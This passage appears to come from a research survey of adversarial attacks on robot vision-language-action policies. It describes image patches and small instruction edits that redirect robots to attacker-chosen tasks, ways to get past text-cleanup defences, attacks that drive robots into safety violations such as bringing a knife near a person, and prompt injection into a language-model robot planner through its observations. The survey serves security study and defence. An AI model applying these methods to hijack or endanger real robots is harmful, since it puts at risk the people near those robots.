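| Rebuilt targets and focus on the stalling point | 89.2% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |

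For this policy on seen layouts, rebuilding the targets added 14.8 points for whole-image disturbances and 14.4 for patches. Focusing on the point where the run stalls added another 30.8 points for whole-image disturbances, about twice the gain from rebuilding the targets, but only 4.8 for patches. Both steps require live runs.

The fixed version in this test was also weaker than the recorded-image attack in the main results, which reached 54.8% for whole images and 56.0% for patches on the same policy. The attack with only rebuilt targets beat that stronger attack by only 3.6 and 8.8 points, respectively. This is modest evidence that out-of-date targets weaken an attack, and the large headline gain depends on combining the two parts.

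Without the focus on the stalling point, tuning often undid earlier progress. From one round to the next, the matching part of the run became longer in 27.5% of comparisons and shorter in 21.9%. With the focus, it became longer in 61.6% and shorter in 7.7%. Cowling cites a related finding that, for policies not under attack, error on recorded actions predicts success better if the tester counts only the critical parts of the task.

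Ye and colleagues also measured action error on images from attacked runs. They ran two disturbances on PI, one tuned with fixed targets and one with rebuilt targets, and evaluated each on the images from both runs. The one tuned with rebuilt targets had a 30% lower average error and a lower error in 42 of 50 combinations of task and layout. It also redirected the robot more often. A single-step measurement can therefore identify the better attack if the images come from attacked runs, but a tester has to run the attack to get those images.

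Old attacked runs are less useful for tuning than current ones. In another test on PI, Ye and colleagues pooled states from all earlier rounds, as DAgger does, instead of using only the latest round. The ASR on seen layouts fell from 58.4% to 36.4%, lower than with fixed targets. They suggest that earlier disturbances led the robot to states that the current one no longer reaches. DAgger's policy benefits from learning how to act in many states, but a small disturbance may have too little capacity to also cover states that won't occur.

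Live tuning doesn't make up for tuning a patch to match the wrong output. Ye and colleagues also used patches in SimplerEnv to attack InstructVLA, a policy that writes out its reasoning before acting. A patch tuned to match only the actions succeeded in 8.8% of runs on seen layouts, and live tuning raised this only to 12.8%. TRAP, an existing attack that matches both the written reasoning and the actions, reached 64.0% with recorded images and 72.8% with TRACO. Each score covers 125 runs, so TRAP's gain is 11 runs.

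### A lasting wrong action is not a different task

An attack on the instruction also has to keep working as the images change. Jones, Robey and colleagues showed in 2025 that added text could make OpenVLA keep outputting a chosen action over many steps. Puthumanaillam and colleagues call this persistence and argue that it isn't enough for redirection.

To put the bowl on the stove, the robot has to keep its gripper open while reaching for the bowl, close it to carry the bowl, and open it again at the end. An attack that holds the gripper open throughout can score perfectly at every query and still never move the bowl. A fixed timetable of actions would also be fragile, because the right moment to close the gripper depends on how long the reach took.

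### One altered instruction for the whole run

Puthumanaillam and colleagues' attack has to produce this changing sequence with a single sentence. Their search scores each candidate sentence by whether the policy's actions are closer to those it would take under the attacker's instruction or under the user's. It then runs the most promising candidates in the simulator and adds the states the robot reaches to the set used for scoring.

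The sentence may differ from the user's instruction by at most 12 character edits, and it may not mention the attacker's target or tell the robot to ignore the original command. It must also pass automatic checks, including one by a language model judge, that it still describes the user's task. Successful sentences used 3.4 edits on average across the policies.

Redirection succeeded in more than 90% of episodes for seven of the nine policy families, counting only episodes in which the policy could do both tasks. The exceptions were Octo, at 88.6%, and VLA-0, at 82.8%. VLA-0 writes its actions as text and combines eight predictions for each action, which might make it harder to steer, although nobody has tested this.

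Another experiment on π0.5 helps to explain how a fixed sentence can control a changing sequence of movements. Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced the network's internal values for the altered destination word with those for the original word. The first actions then no longer resembled those for the attacker's task. Doing the same for words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The altered word apparently makes the policy represent a different destination, and the policy then uses its existing skills to grasp, carry and release the object. If that is right, the attacker doesn't have to control each movement, but can only redirect the robot to tasks it can already do.

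To find out what the live runs add, they compared several versions of the search on π0.5 and LIBERO-Goal:

| Search method | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random changes that pass the checks | 11.7% |
| Scores on fixed images | 54.8% |
| Full method without adding states from attacked runs | 79.3% |
| States from attacked runs, but no comparison with the user's instruction | 71.6% |
| Full method | 95.1% |

The full method beat the search on fixed images by 40 points. But the version that only left out the states from attacked runs lost just 16 points. The study lists the same ingredients for both of these weaker searches, so it is unclear why they scored so differently. One possibility is that the better one still ran its candidates before choosing among them. The benefit of adding attacked states could be anywhere between these two figures. (For the full method, the study also reports an ASR of 97.9%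 on the same policy and suite.)

According to the study, the full method needed 41.6 policy queries per success, compared with 238.7 for the search on fixed images. The lower figure can't be right by the study's own definition, which should include an ordinary run, a run with the attacker's instruction and a final check. At about 100 steps per run and five steps per query, those three runs alone would take about 60 queries. The figures may still show which search uses fewer queries, but not how many an attacker would need.

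This search keeps states from earlier rounds, although doing so hurt the attack in Ye and colleagues' test. It may do less harm here because Puthumanaillam and colleagues use the pooled states only to draw up a shortlist. They make the final choice by running the candidates, so an out-of-date state can waste effort but can't make a failed run count as a success.

### Cleaning up the instruction

A robot's owner can process the text before it reaches the policy. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways of doing this on π0.5 and LIBERO-Goal. The attacker searched for new attacks with each defence in place, which makes the test much harder to pass than one that replays old attacks.

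| Processing | Ordinary success retained | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Replace unusual character forms with standard ones | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Remove extra spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replace with the closest known command | 94.2% | 7.4% |

The first three defences don't correct ordinary misspellings, so the attacker can switch to those. Spelling correction repairs most of them but misses some words broken up by symbols. It can also damage a valid instruction. For example, it may change "pan" to "pen" if "pan" is missing from its vocabulary. The strongest defence compares the text with a list of known commands and passes on only the closest match. The attacks that still succeed make it choose the wrong command.

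The rules of the test favour the last two defences. The test allows an altered sentence only if a spelling corrector can recover the user's task from it and a text matcher ranks the user's command clearly first, and the defences use almost the same corrector and matcher. A real attacker wouldn't have to follow these rules. An attacker who could replace the whole instruction with another command on the list would get past the matching every time, although a user who saw the text would notice.

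The matching also means that the robot acts only on listed commands. A request to move a mug next to a plate might become "put the mug on the plate" because the list has nothing closer. The 94.2% in the table doesn't reflect this limitation, since every test instruction has a counterpart on the list. With such a list, the instruction does little more than select a task, like the task number in Sendai and colleagues' small policies, which removes much of the reason for using a VLA. That may be acceptable for a robot with ten fixed jobs, but not for one that should handle any request.

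Cleaning up the text probably wouldn't stop a disturbance in the image. When Ye and colleagues reworded the user's instructions in LIBERO, TRACO's whole-image disturbances still succeeded in 81.2% of runs on seen layouts, compared with 85.2% with the original wording. Simple image processing hasn't helped much against patches either. In the partial-observation study, Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred each image before the policy received it, and the average failure rate fell from 81.0% to 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring.

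### Whether the attacker could rehearse

Both studies let the attacker practise on the victim's policy in the victim's environment, so their success rates may be a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on a robot that the attacker can't access beforehand.

The objection applies most strongly to Puthumanaillam and colleagues' results. Their search can run up to 128 candidate sentences in one episode, and they test the best one in that same episode, from the same starting state. For policies whose output is partly random, they also fix the random seed. An ASR of 95.1% therefore means the search found a working sentence for nearly every episode it tried, but it doesn't measure how often that sentence would work if the bowl stood somewhere else.

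When TRACO tested its image attacks on unseen layouts, the average attack success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.9% for whole-image disturbances and from 53.5% to 50.6% for patches. Tuning an attack in the exact scene therefore helps but isn't essential, at least when the policy and the pair of tasks stay the same.

Changing the policy has a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues took the patches they had tuned on InstructVLA and tried them on a variant that skips the written reasoning and also receives the arm's joint positions. The best ASR on seen layouts fell from 72.8% to 12.0%. Paraphrasing the user's instruction also reduced the ASR on the original InstructVLA, to 19.6%, slightly below the 24.4% for patches tuned on recorded images. Live tuning had improved these patches under the conditions used in tuning but had not made them more robust to new wording.

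An attacker doesn't always need the model's parameters to practice an attack. Wu and colleagues trained a black-box attacker without them in SABER, but it only disrupts runs, which is easier than getting the robot to complete a task the attacker chose.

Disruption also requires much less observation. Wang and colleagues, who consider access to a whole run unrealistic, limited their attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames of an ordinary run, or half a second to two seconds at LIBERO's 20 steps per second. Their patch made an average of 81.0% of OpenVLA's runs fail when tuned on 30 frames and 58.7% when tuned on 10. When they tuned UADA, one of the 2024 patches, on 10 frames, only 23.6% of runs failed, about the same as with no patch. Their attacker still needed information from inside the model. No one has shown task redirection from so little observation.

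For attackers who have the right policy and a simulator, tuning an attack on live runs takes little computing time. On PI, TRACO needed about 50 live runs and 89 minutes on one graphics processor per pair of tasks. The attack tuned on recorded images took 396 minutes because it used far more tuning steps. Getting the right policy may not be hard either, since Puthumanaillam and colleagues used publicly released models for all their LIBERO tests. If a robot runs such a model unchanged, an attacker can practise on an identical copy. The InstructVLA results suggest that a patch tuned on the public version could lose most of its effect if the owner has retrained the model privately, but those results cover only one pair of variants.

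## What remains after an attack stops

Most of the tests described so far keep the patch or the altered instruction in place until the run ends. A real attack may stop sooner, because somebody moves the object carrying the patch or a monitor detects and masks the patch. The policy then receives ordinary images again, but the arm and the objects are still where the attack left them. If the patch made the arm push the bowl up against the stove, the policy has to continue from there with fewer steps left.

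In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues removed the patch partway through the run and measured how often the robot could still finish its task. If the patch stays in view, the policy keeps making new wrong movements until the end, so the test can't show how much of the damage would remain after the patch is gone.

### Stopping the attack partway

Wu and colleagues define the recoverability of a state $s$ as the chance that the unattacked policy $\pi$ completes the task from there within the $H$ steps that remain:

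$$Q_\pi(s,H) = \Pr(\text{success within } H \text{ steps} \mid s,\ \pi,\ \text{no patch})$$

OpenVLA-OFT and the simulator always give the same result from the same state, so for a single state this value is either 0 or 1. The recovery rate is the share of episodes in which it is 1. Recovery depends on the policy and the time left as well as the scene, so a state can be unrecoverable for OpenVLA-OFT even if a person steering the arm could easily finish the task.

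*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the patch, which distorts how the VLA's image encoder represents the scene and how that representation relates to the instruction. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but not the rest of the model. The attacker doesn't tune the patch to cause any particular movement or to put the robot in states that are hard to recover from, so any lasting damage is a side effect.

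For each episode, Wu and colleagues then did the following:

1. They ran the policy with the patch and looked for the onset of the attack. At each query, they compared the policy's output with and without the patch. The onset is the first of two consecutive queries at which the difference is larger than 95% of the differences that a random patch causes.
2. They saved the state at the onset and again one, two and five action chunks later. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight steps per chunk, so five chunks last two seconds.
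3. They restored each saved state, removed the patch, and let the same policy continue until it succeeded or ran out of steps.
4. They did the same with several control runs, stopping each at the same point in the episode so that the same number of steps remained.

Because the five chunks are counted from the onset, the patch can be in view for longer than that. On LIBERO-Goal, the median onset was at step 10, when the policy receives its first image. On LIBERO-Long, it was at step 58, six chunks later. By then the patch had probably been nudging the arm for more than two seconds, by amounts too small to count as an onset.

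### Restoring exactly the same state

The procedure works only if a restored run behaves as the original would have. Wu and colleagues found that a standard LIBERO snapshot doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves out three things:

- **The gripper's internal command.** The gripper's controller keeps its own record of what it is currently doing. Without that record, the first action after restoring can change by 0.148, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.
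- **The saved observation.** The policy has to receive the same images and arm readings that it would have received at that moment in the original run, so the snapshot must store them.
- **Variables for fixtures and display.** These determine where fixtures such as cabinets stand and how the simulator draws them. Without them, some pixels differed by up to 198 on a scale of 0 to 255, even though the saved physics was identical.

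Any of these faults would add its own disturbance when the attack stops. The tester might then blame the patch for a failure that the restoration caused. Control runs wouldn't necessarily cancel the error, since a wrong gripper command does more harm when the robot is holding a bowl than when its gripper is empty.

To check a snapshot, Wu and colleagues restored it and continued the run without changing anything. They used the snapshot only if the robot repeated its actions exactly, stopped at the same step and had the same outcome.

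Other studies have run into similar problems. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that repeatedly resetting one LIBERO environment can move fixtures by up to 1.3 centimetres, so the team created a new environment for every branch. They also stored the observation, because LIBERO-Plus adds sensor noise as the simulation advances, so a new image would contain different noise. *Two Actions from One State* (2026), which compares the results of different actions from the same starting point, restores the controller's state along with positions, velocities and contacts. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a method for training policies, also saves the state of the random number generator and the number of steps already taken.

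A tester can avoid snapshots by replaying the recorded commands from the start of the episode. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose this method in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* because PhysX, a physics engine that several newer benchmarks use, can't restore a state exactly once objects are touching. Restored runs drifted from the originals by millimetres to centimetres. In LIBERO, replay takes an extra step. LIBERO's version of Robosuite changes its physics engine's starting guess for the contact forces before every step of the simulation, so the tester also has to record that guess and restore it.

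If a policy's output is partly random, a single continuation can't establish whether a particular state is recoverable, even when it starts from an exact snapshot. Gao and colleagues restored a state, tried 16 chunks sampled from the same policy, and let the policy continue after each one. Choosing the chunk with the best result seemed to raise success from 46.1% to 58.3%. But when they chose using three results per chunk and tested the choice on a fresh continuation, only about 9% of the measured gain remained. Most of the apparent difference between chunks had come from luck later in the run. One continuation per episode still gives a fair average over many episodes.

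### What each control rules out

A low recovery rate after the patch is gone could have several causes that have little to do with the attack's design, so Wu and colleagues included four kinds of control run to test for them.

**The clean run** has no disturbance. If it succeeds from the same point in the episode, the task was feasible and a robot on its normal course had enough steps left to finish it.

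**The random patch** shows how much recoverability the robot loses just because something covers part of the image.

**An action error of equal size** tests whether any large error would have done the same damage. At each query in the attacked run, Wu and colleagues measured how much the patch changed the action, averaged over all the numbers in the action. In the control run, they gave the policy clean images and added a random error of the same average size to its action.

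Random errors partly cancel each other. If the policy made no corrections, five equal errors in random directions would typically move the arm about 2.2 times as far as one error, while five in the same direction would move it five times as far. The fixed-direction error tests whether pushing the arm steadily in one direction explains the result. It has the same size at each query as the patch's error but keeps one randomly chosen direction throughout the episode.

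### Recovery rates after the patch is gone

The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot still completed its task after the disturbance ended. It includes only episodes in which the clean run succeeded.

| Chunks after onset | Optimised patch | Fixed-direction error | Random-direction error | Random patch | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
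| Long, 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
| Long, 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| Long, 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| Goal, 0 | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 93 |
| Goal, 1 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
| Goal, 2 | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
| Goal, 5 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

After five chunks on Long, the robot could recover in 25 of 69 episodes with the optimised patch and in 60 of 69 with the fixed-direction error, a difference of 50.7 percentage points (95% interval 37.7 to 62.3). The patch did more lasting damage than the fixed-direction error on all ten Long tasks and on nine of the ten Goal tasks, with no difference on the tenth, so the result isn't due to a few unusual tasks.

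Wu and colleagues started with 100 episodes per suite and counted an episode only if every kind of run had a valid state at the chosen point. If the patch never had a sustained effect in an episode, that episode has no onset and can't appear in the table. The rates therefore apply only to attacks that had already had a sustained effect, in episodes the robot would otherwise have completed.

Base OpenVLA, which succeeds in only about half of Long episodes without an attack, lost even more. Five chunks after the onset, it recovered in one of 33 episodes with the optimised patch and in 14 of 33 with the random one, a difference of 39.4 percentage points (interval 24.2 to 57.6). This test had no controls for the size or direction of the action error, so it rules out fewer explanations.

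### Why the patch does more lasting harm

The optimised patch's errors tend to keep their direction. Wu and colleagues compared the errors at consecutive queries using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On Long, the average was 0.81 for the optimised patch and 0.37 for the random patch. But the fixed-direction error has a similarity of 1 by design and did much less harm, so a steady direction can't fully explain the harm the optimised patch does.

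Wu and colleagues don't identify what else is responsible. One untested possibility is that the patch interferes with the policy's corrections. A fixed error pushes the same way whatever the robot does, so the policy can partly compensate by steering against it. But the patch's effect depends on the whole image, which changes as the arm moves, so the patch could cancel each new correction.

The errors aren't perfectly matched either. They are matched on their average over all the numbers in an action, so a large error in the gripper command alone counts the same as a small error in every number, although only the large one is likely to make the robot drop a bowl. Wu and colleagues also added the control errors before the simulator limited each action to its permitted range, which could have made the executed errors smaller than intended. These differences might account for part of the 50-point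 gap, but probably not all of it.

### What the failed runs looked like

In all the failed runs, the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. Wu and colleagues conclude that the patch mostly made the task harder to finish in time and didn't do irreversible damage.

Running out of time is weak evidence that the robot could have finished the task with more steps, since almost every failed LIBERO run ends that way. A run would also time out if a bottle had fallen where the gripper couldn't pick it up. A direct test would be to give the robot extra steps and count how many more runs succeed.

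On Long, the attacked robots touched the scene for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 3.9 with the random patch and 0.5 in the clean run, so they may have moved some objects. On Goal there was almost no contact in any condition, yet recoverability still fell to 39.3%. The problem there was probably the position of the arm, which would fit OpenVLA-OFT's poor results on LIBERO-Plus when the arm started in a different pose. A policy with that weakness can fail even when no object is broken, and one trained on more varied arm positions might recover from many of the same states.

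### How quickly a defence has to act

The recovery rates also limit how well any defence can work if it acts only after an attack has begun. If a monitor detects the patch one chunk (0.4 seconds) after the onset and removes it perfectly from every later image, the robot can still complete 70.7% of these Long episodes. If the monitor takes two seconds, the robot can complete 36.2%.

Wu and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the patch in view. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on states from attacked runs, choosing those from which the original policy succeeded without the patch and failed with it. They trained it to produce, from the patched image, the action that the original policy produced from the clean image. In the tests, the adapter took over one or five chunks after the onset and faced patches it hadn't been trained on.

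They compared it with three simpler forms of training. One altered the colours and brightness of ordinary demonstration images, another pasted patches onto those images, and a third used attacked states from only the shortest attack duration. The table shows how often the robot completed its task:

| Training | Long, after 1 chunk | Long, after 5 chunks | Goal, after 1 chunk | Goal, after 5 chunks |
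|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Altered colours and brightness | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Patches on demonstrations | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Attacked states, shortest duration | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| Full adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Waiting four more chunks lowered the adapter's score by 26.9 points on Long and 48.8 on Goal. The three methods that trained on patched images differed by much less, and none was consistently best. Wu and colleagues say their adapter didn't outperform the simpler methods. On this evidence, a developer should first try pasting patches onto existing demonstrations, which is much less work than collecting states from attacked runs.

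The comparison is small, with 26 episodes on Long and 28 on Goal for each of three training runs, and could easily miss a modest advantage. The experimenters also chose when the adapter took over, whereas a real monitor would sometimes react late or miss the attack. False alarms would also be a problem if switching to the adapter disrupted ordinary runs. The adapter avoids much of this problem because it succeeded in 93.3% of unattacked Long runs, the same as the original policy.

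### Faults that aren't attacks

A robot can also get into an unrecoverable state without an attacker. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed its task.

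We can learn little about an attack from a falling recovery rate alone. Jo and colleagues showed that long disturbances leave lasting effects, but they didn't include controls with matched errors, so we can't tell from their result whether locked joints are worse than other disturbances of the same size. They did find that random action errors and locked joints lead the robot into clearly different states, so robustness to one may not carry over to the other.

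Correcting each action separately didn't help much in their tests. With one joint locked for the whole run, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO fell from 96.6% to 48.4%, averaged over the seven joints. With a standard method that recalculates each movement around the locked joint, it was 46.8%, even though the researchers specified which joint was faulty. Their own module, which infers the fault from the arm's recent movements and is trained to steer the arm back towards the path of a fault-free run, raised the average to 55.2%. Like the defences against patches, it limits the deviation while the disturbance continues.

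*HELM* (2026), a paper on a memory system for VLAs, measures recovery from a single sudden change. Partway through a LIBERO-Long task, the tester either moves an object by up to 5 centimetres in each direction or switches the gripper between open and closed, then counts how often the robot still finishes. This tests how a policy handles accidents, but it doesn't produce the states that an attack reaches by misleading the policy over many steps.

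### Attacks on half an episode

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on the first half of an episode with attacks on the second half. They attacked four Dreamer-type agents, which aren't VLAs. These agents keep an internal memory, update it with each new image and use it to choose their next action.

On four simulated control tasks, they scored each agent's performance over several attack strengths, with 1 as the maximum. For an attack designed to make new images conflict with the agent's own predictions, the scores averaged over the four agents were:

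| Images attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.55 |
| First half of the episode | 0.73 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.80 |
| Every second image | 0.78 |
| Every fourth image | 0.94 |

All four agents did worse when the attack came in the first half, although both versions changed the same number of images. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that an early attack corrupts the agent's memory, which the agent keeps acting on after the images return to normal. The result of attacking every fourth image suggests that a few clean images in a row can largely repair the memory.

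But an early attack also leaves the simulated body in a bad position, and a late one leaves no clean period in which earlier mistakes could do more damage. The comparison doesn't separate these effects from those of the corrupted memory. A tester could separate them by restoring the physical state from an attacked run and giving the agent a memory built from clean images of that state.

OpenVLA-OFT computes each chunk from the current images and arm readings and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so the lasting damage that Wu and colleagues measured must lie in the simulated world, including the position of the arm and the state of its controllers. If a VLA had a memory, an attack could damage both that memory and the simulated world, and removing the patch would not immediately repair either.

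### Patches tuned on the start of a run

An attacker can also stop observing early and leave the patch in place, as in the partial-observation study by Wang and colleagues. The patch can then cause new errors at every query, so later failures in these runs aren't evidence of lasting damage.

The patches took effect at once. On Long, the first action after a patch appeared usually pointed 30 to 60 degrees away from the direction the robot would otherwise have taken. In the example runs, the robot briefly tried to recover and then veered off again. Under UPA, a 2024 patch attack, however, it typically got back on course with the patch still there.

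The number of opening frames the attacker needs to observe depends on the task. A patch tuned on the first 10 frames of a run made 83.2% of Object runs fail but only 33.4% of Spatial runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the short, tightly constrained movements in Spatial let the robot correct small deviations before the task ends. Observing more frames didn't always help the attacker. Going from 30 to 40 frames slightly reduced the failure rate on the three shorter suites, where starting the attack later leaves less of the run to disrupt, but raised it from 86.6% to 89.1% on Long.

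Recovering also took time. Wang and colleagues report a second score that counts a failed run as 1 and a successful run as the share of its spare steps that the attack used up. This score was 67.6% on Spatial with 10 frames, about twice the failure rate, so the runs that still succeeded must have lost about half of their spare steps on average. A tighter step limit would have made some of them fail.

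## Attackers who plan a sequence of interventions

An attacker who can alter a robot's camera feed can change one image, leave the next ten alone, and then change another depending on what the robot has done, rather than relying on one fixed patch or instruction. The attacker has to choose when to act as well as what to change, and a change that does little damage at first can make a later one much more effective.

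### The attacker's decision problem

The attacker faces a sequential decision problem, like planning moves in a game. The state is the arrangement $s$ of the robot and the objects, together with the attacker's remaining budget $b$. At each query, the attacker picks a change $\delta$ to the image from a permitted set $D$, which includes making no change. A change uses $c(\delta)$ of the budget, and making no change uses none. The attacker receives a payoff $G$ only at the end, for example 1 if the robot has failed its task and 0 otherwise.

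In the notation used earlier for the loop, a change $\delta$ leads to the next state

$$s' = F\big(s,\ U_m(\Pi(\tau,\ g(s)+\delta))\big)$$

Let $V_k(s,b)$ be the best payoff the attacker can still get from query $k$ onwards. Then

$$V_k(s,b) = \max_{\delta\in D,\ c(\delta)\le b} V_{k+1}\big(s',\ b-c(\delta)\big), \qquad V_K(s,b) = G(s)$$

If the policy or the physics is partly random, the attacker maximises the average over the possible next states. The policy doesn't adapt to the attacker during the run, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like the physics.

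An attacker's best sequence of interventions can differ from the one that makes the most damaging choice at each step. In an invented example, a robot picks up a bowl in two queries, first positioning the gripper and then grasping and lifting.

| Intervention at the first query | Failure rate if the attack stops there | Failure rate after the best second intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35% |
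| Close the gripper early | 30% | 45% |
| Turn the gripper slightly | 5% | 90% |

Closing the gripper early does the most immediate damage, but the next image shows the closed gripper, and the policy often opens it and tries again. Turning the gripper slightly rarely matters by itself, but it leaves the robot holding the bowl by its rim, where a second small disturbance makes the bowl slip.

An attacker who always picks the intervention that does the most immediate damage closes the gripper early and reaches a failure rate of 45%, while one who plans ahead turns the gripper slightly and reaches 90%. That turn would look almost harmless in a single-step test on the first image. An attacker who can intervene only once does best by waiting until the second query, which gives a failure rate of 35%.

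Finding the best sequence is easy with two queries, but three choices at each of 20 queries give about 3.5 billion sequences. In a game with few distinct positions, a computer can work backwards from the end and reuse its results, but the states of a simulated robot arm almost never repeat exactly, so attackers use shortcuts.

### From Atari games to robots

The first shortcuts came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked programs that played five Atari games. They formulated the attacker's problem using a yes-or-no variable for whether to attack at each step and a limit on the number of steps attacked.

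Their timed attack changes the image only when the program strongly prefers one action to another, as measured by the gap between the probabilities of its most and least preferred actions. In the game Pong, the gap is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when the ball is far away. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. The timing depends only on the current state, so the attack doesn't plan how one intervention could prepare for another.

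Lin and colleagues' second attack plans a sequence of actions to try to bring the game to a chosen state. The attacker tests many action sequences in a model that predicts future images, picks the one that ends closest to the target, and changes the current image so that the program takes the first action. It then plans again from the state the game has reached. For targets less than 40 steps away, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. In the other two, random enemies made the predictions less accurate. The researchers generated the targets by playing random actions from the same starting point, so every target was reachable but not necessarily harmful. The result shows that an attacker can steer a program, but it is weaker evidence of how much damage that would do.

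*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a greedy method for estimating the worst outcome that any sequence of small image changes could cause. At each step, the method takes all the actions that a small change to the image might cause and picks the one the program rates lowest. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas a full search requires computation that grows exponentially.

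A full search was feasible only for a small problem, earning the first point within 80 frames of the road-crossing game Freeway. The greedy estimate, which chooses the worst action at each step, matched the full search in every episode at three of five attack strengths. At the other two, it missed a worse sequence in 3 of 40 episodes. Greedy attacks are therefore sometimes nearly optimal. But crossing a road may offer few chances for an early move to set up a later one, and the greedy estimate could miss more in a task with grasping and stacking.

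An attack that tries to change the program's action at every frame can fall much further short of the worst case. In the game RoadRunner, one program trained to resist attacks scored 45,870 points without an attack and 44,300 with such an attack on every frame. For the same program and attack strength, Oikarinen and colleagues' greedy estimate of the worst-case score was zero. That estimate may be too pessimistic because it includes some actions that no permitted change could cause, so the true worst case could be anywhere between zero and 44,300.

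Later attackers, such as the one in STA, the study of driving policies, have learned from data when to intervene instead of following a fixed rule. In a 2025 study of robot arms, the attacker also learned its timing but had a different kind of reward.

### Breaking safety rules instead of failing the task

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, count an attack as successful if the robot breaks a physical safety rule, whether or not it finishes its task. They based their rules on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people, and sorted violations into three categories:

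- In a critical violation, a robot using a dangerous tool such as a knife comes too close to a person.
- In a dangerous violation, the arm or the object it carries moves too fast near a person, or the gripper lets go at the wrong time.
- In a risky violation, the robot touches something it should stay clear of.

They built nine simulated scenarios, three per category, and generated 2,400 sequences of images and actions. The scenarios include cutting an apple, putting a cup on a plate and pouring wine.

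A goal such as "bring the knife near the person" doesn't specify what the arm should do at each frame, but an attack on an image needs a specific target. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the attack leader, for each scenario. It takes the current images and the violation category, and outputs a direction and strength for pushing the arm's next movement. A standard white-box method then looks for a small change to the image that makes the policy output the altered movement. The target changes as the robot moves, as it does in TRACO. The leader learns from examples of how to reach a violation, so it approximates a plan without searching through sequences.

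The team attacked two fairly small policies, Baku and ACT, with 20 test runs per scenario. These are the average attack success rates for each category, calculated from the results for the nine scenarios:

| | Baku | ACT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 83% | 60% | 72% |
| Dangerous | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Risky | 53% | 47% | 50% |

The paper's text gives 52%, 67% and 50% for the two policies together, which doesn't match its table. By either set of figures, the attack succeeded at least half the time in each category. But the rates for single scenarios range from 10% to 100%, and six of the 18 combinations of policy and scenario are below 50%.

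The table also has no violation rates for unattacked runs. In SafeVLA-Bench, even good policies often broke safety rules in ordinary runs. Its rules and tasks differ from ANNIE's, but some of the violations in ANNIE might have happened even without the attack.

Task failure would have been a poor substitute for this score. When Baku had to put an apple on a plate, the attack caused a violation in 70% of runs but reduced its successes by only 20%. When ACT had to put a cup on a plate, the attack made every run fail but caused a violation in only 20% of them.

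In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 10% of the time when they pushed the arm in random directions, 30% when they always pushed it towards the person, and 50% when they followed the leader. This supports choosing the target from the current state. But if each rate comes from 20 runs, as in the main tests, following the leader succeeded in only four more runs than always pushing towards the person.

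Huang and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to change every frame. In one scenario with Baku, the attack succeeded in all runs when it changed every frame. It also succeeded in all runs when it changed about one frame in three, attacking often at the start of the movement and rarely near the end. Attacking at a fixed interval of two or three frames changed nearly the same number of frames but succeeded less often. The benefit of better timing fits the earlier analysis, in which an early error matters most when errors grow, but it was shown in only one scenario, on the policy that was easier to disrupt.

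The attack also needed a lot of preparation. The leader worked poorly on tasks it hadn't been trained on. When the attacker tuned the image changes on a substitute model instead of the real one, success against ACT fell from 50% to 10%. When the team recorded attacked actions and replayed them on a real arm holding a knife, the arm approached a person in 4 of 10 trials, though these replays didn't test the attack in a closed loop.

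### Two actions against a chain of four

Some robots use a language model to write a plan of named actions, such as "open the microwave", which other software then carries out. These robots are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker gets text into the model's input and the model follows it as an instruction.

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this on LLaMAR, a system in which one language model plans for several robots. The test used a simulated kitchen, GPT-4o-mini as the model, and a limit of 30 steps. The attacker's text entered through either the task instruction or the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the room. The attacker wrote the text in advance and didn't intervene again, so the sequence in this test consists of the actions the robot has to take.

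The shorter goal was to break a mug and an egg, in either order. The longer one had four dependent actions: pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. Nagaraja and colleagues tried both goals with one robot, using the same three styles of text and five runs per combination of style and route.

Their ASR is the average share of the attacker's actions that the robot completed. A rate of 50% on the chain could mean that half the runs completed all four actions, or that every run completed two. The published averages do limit how many runs can have completed everything:

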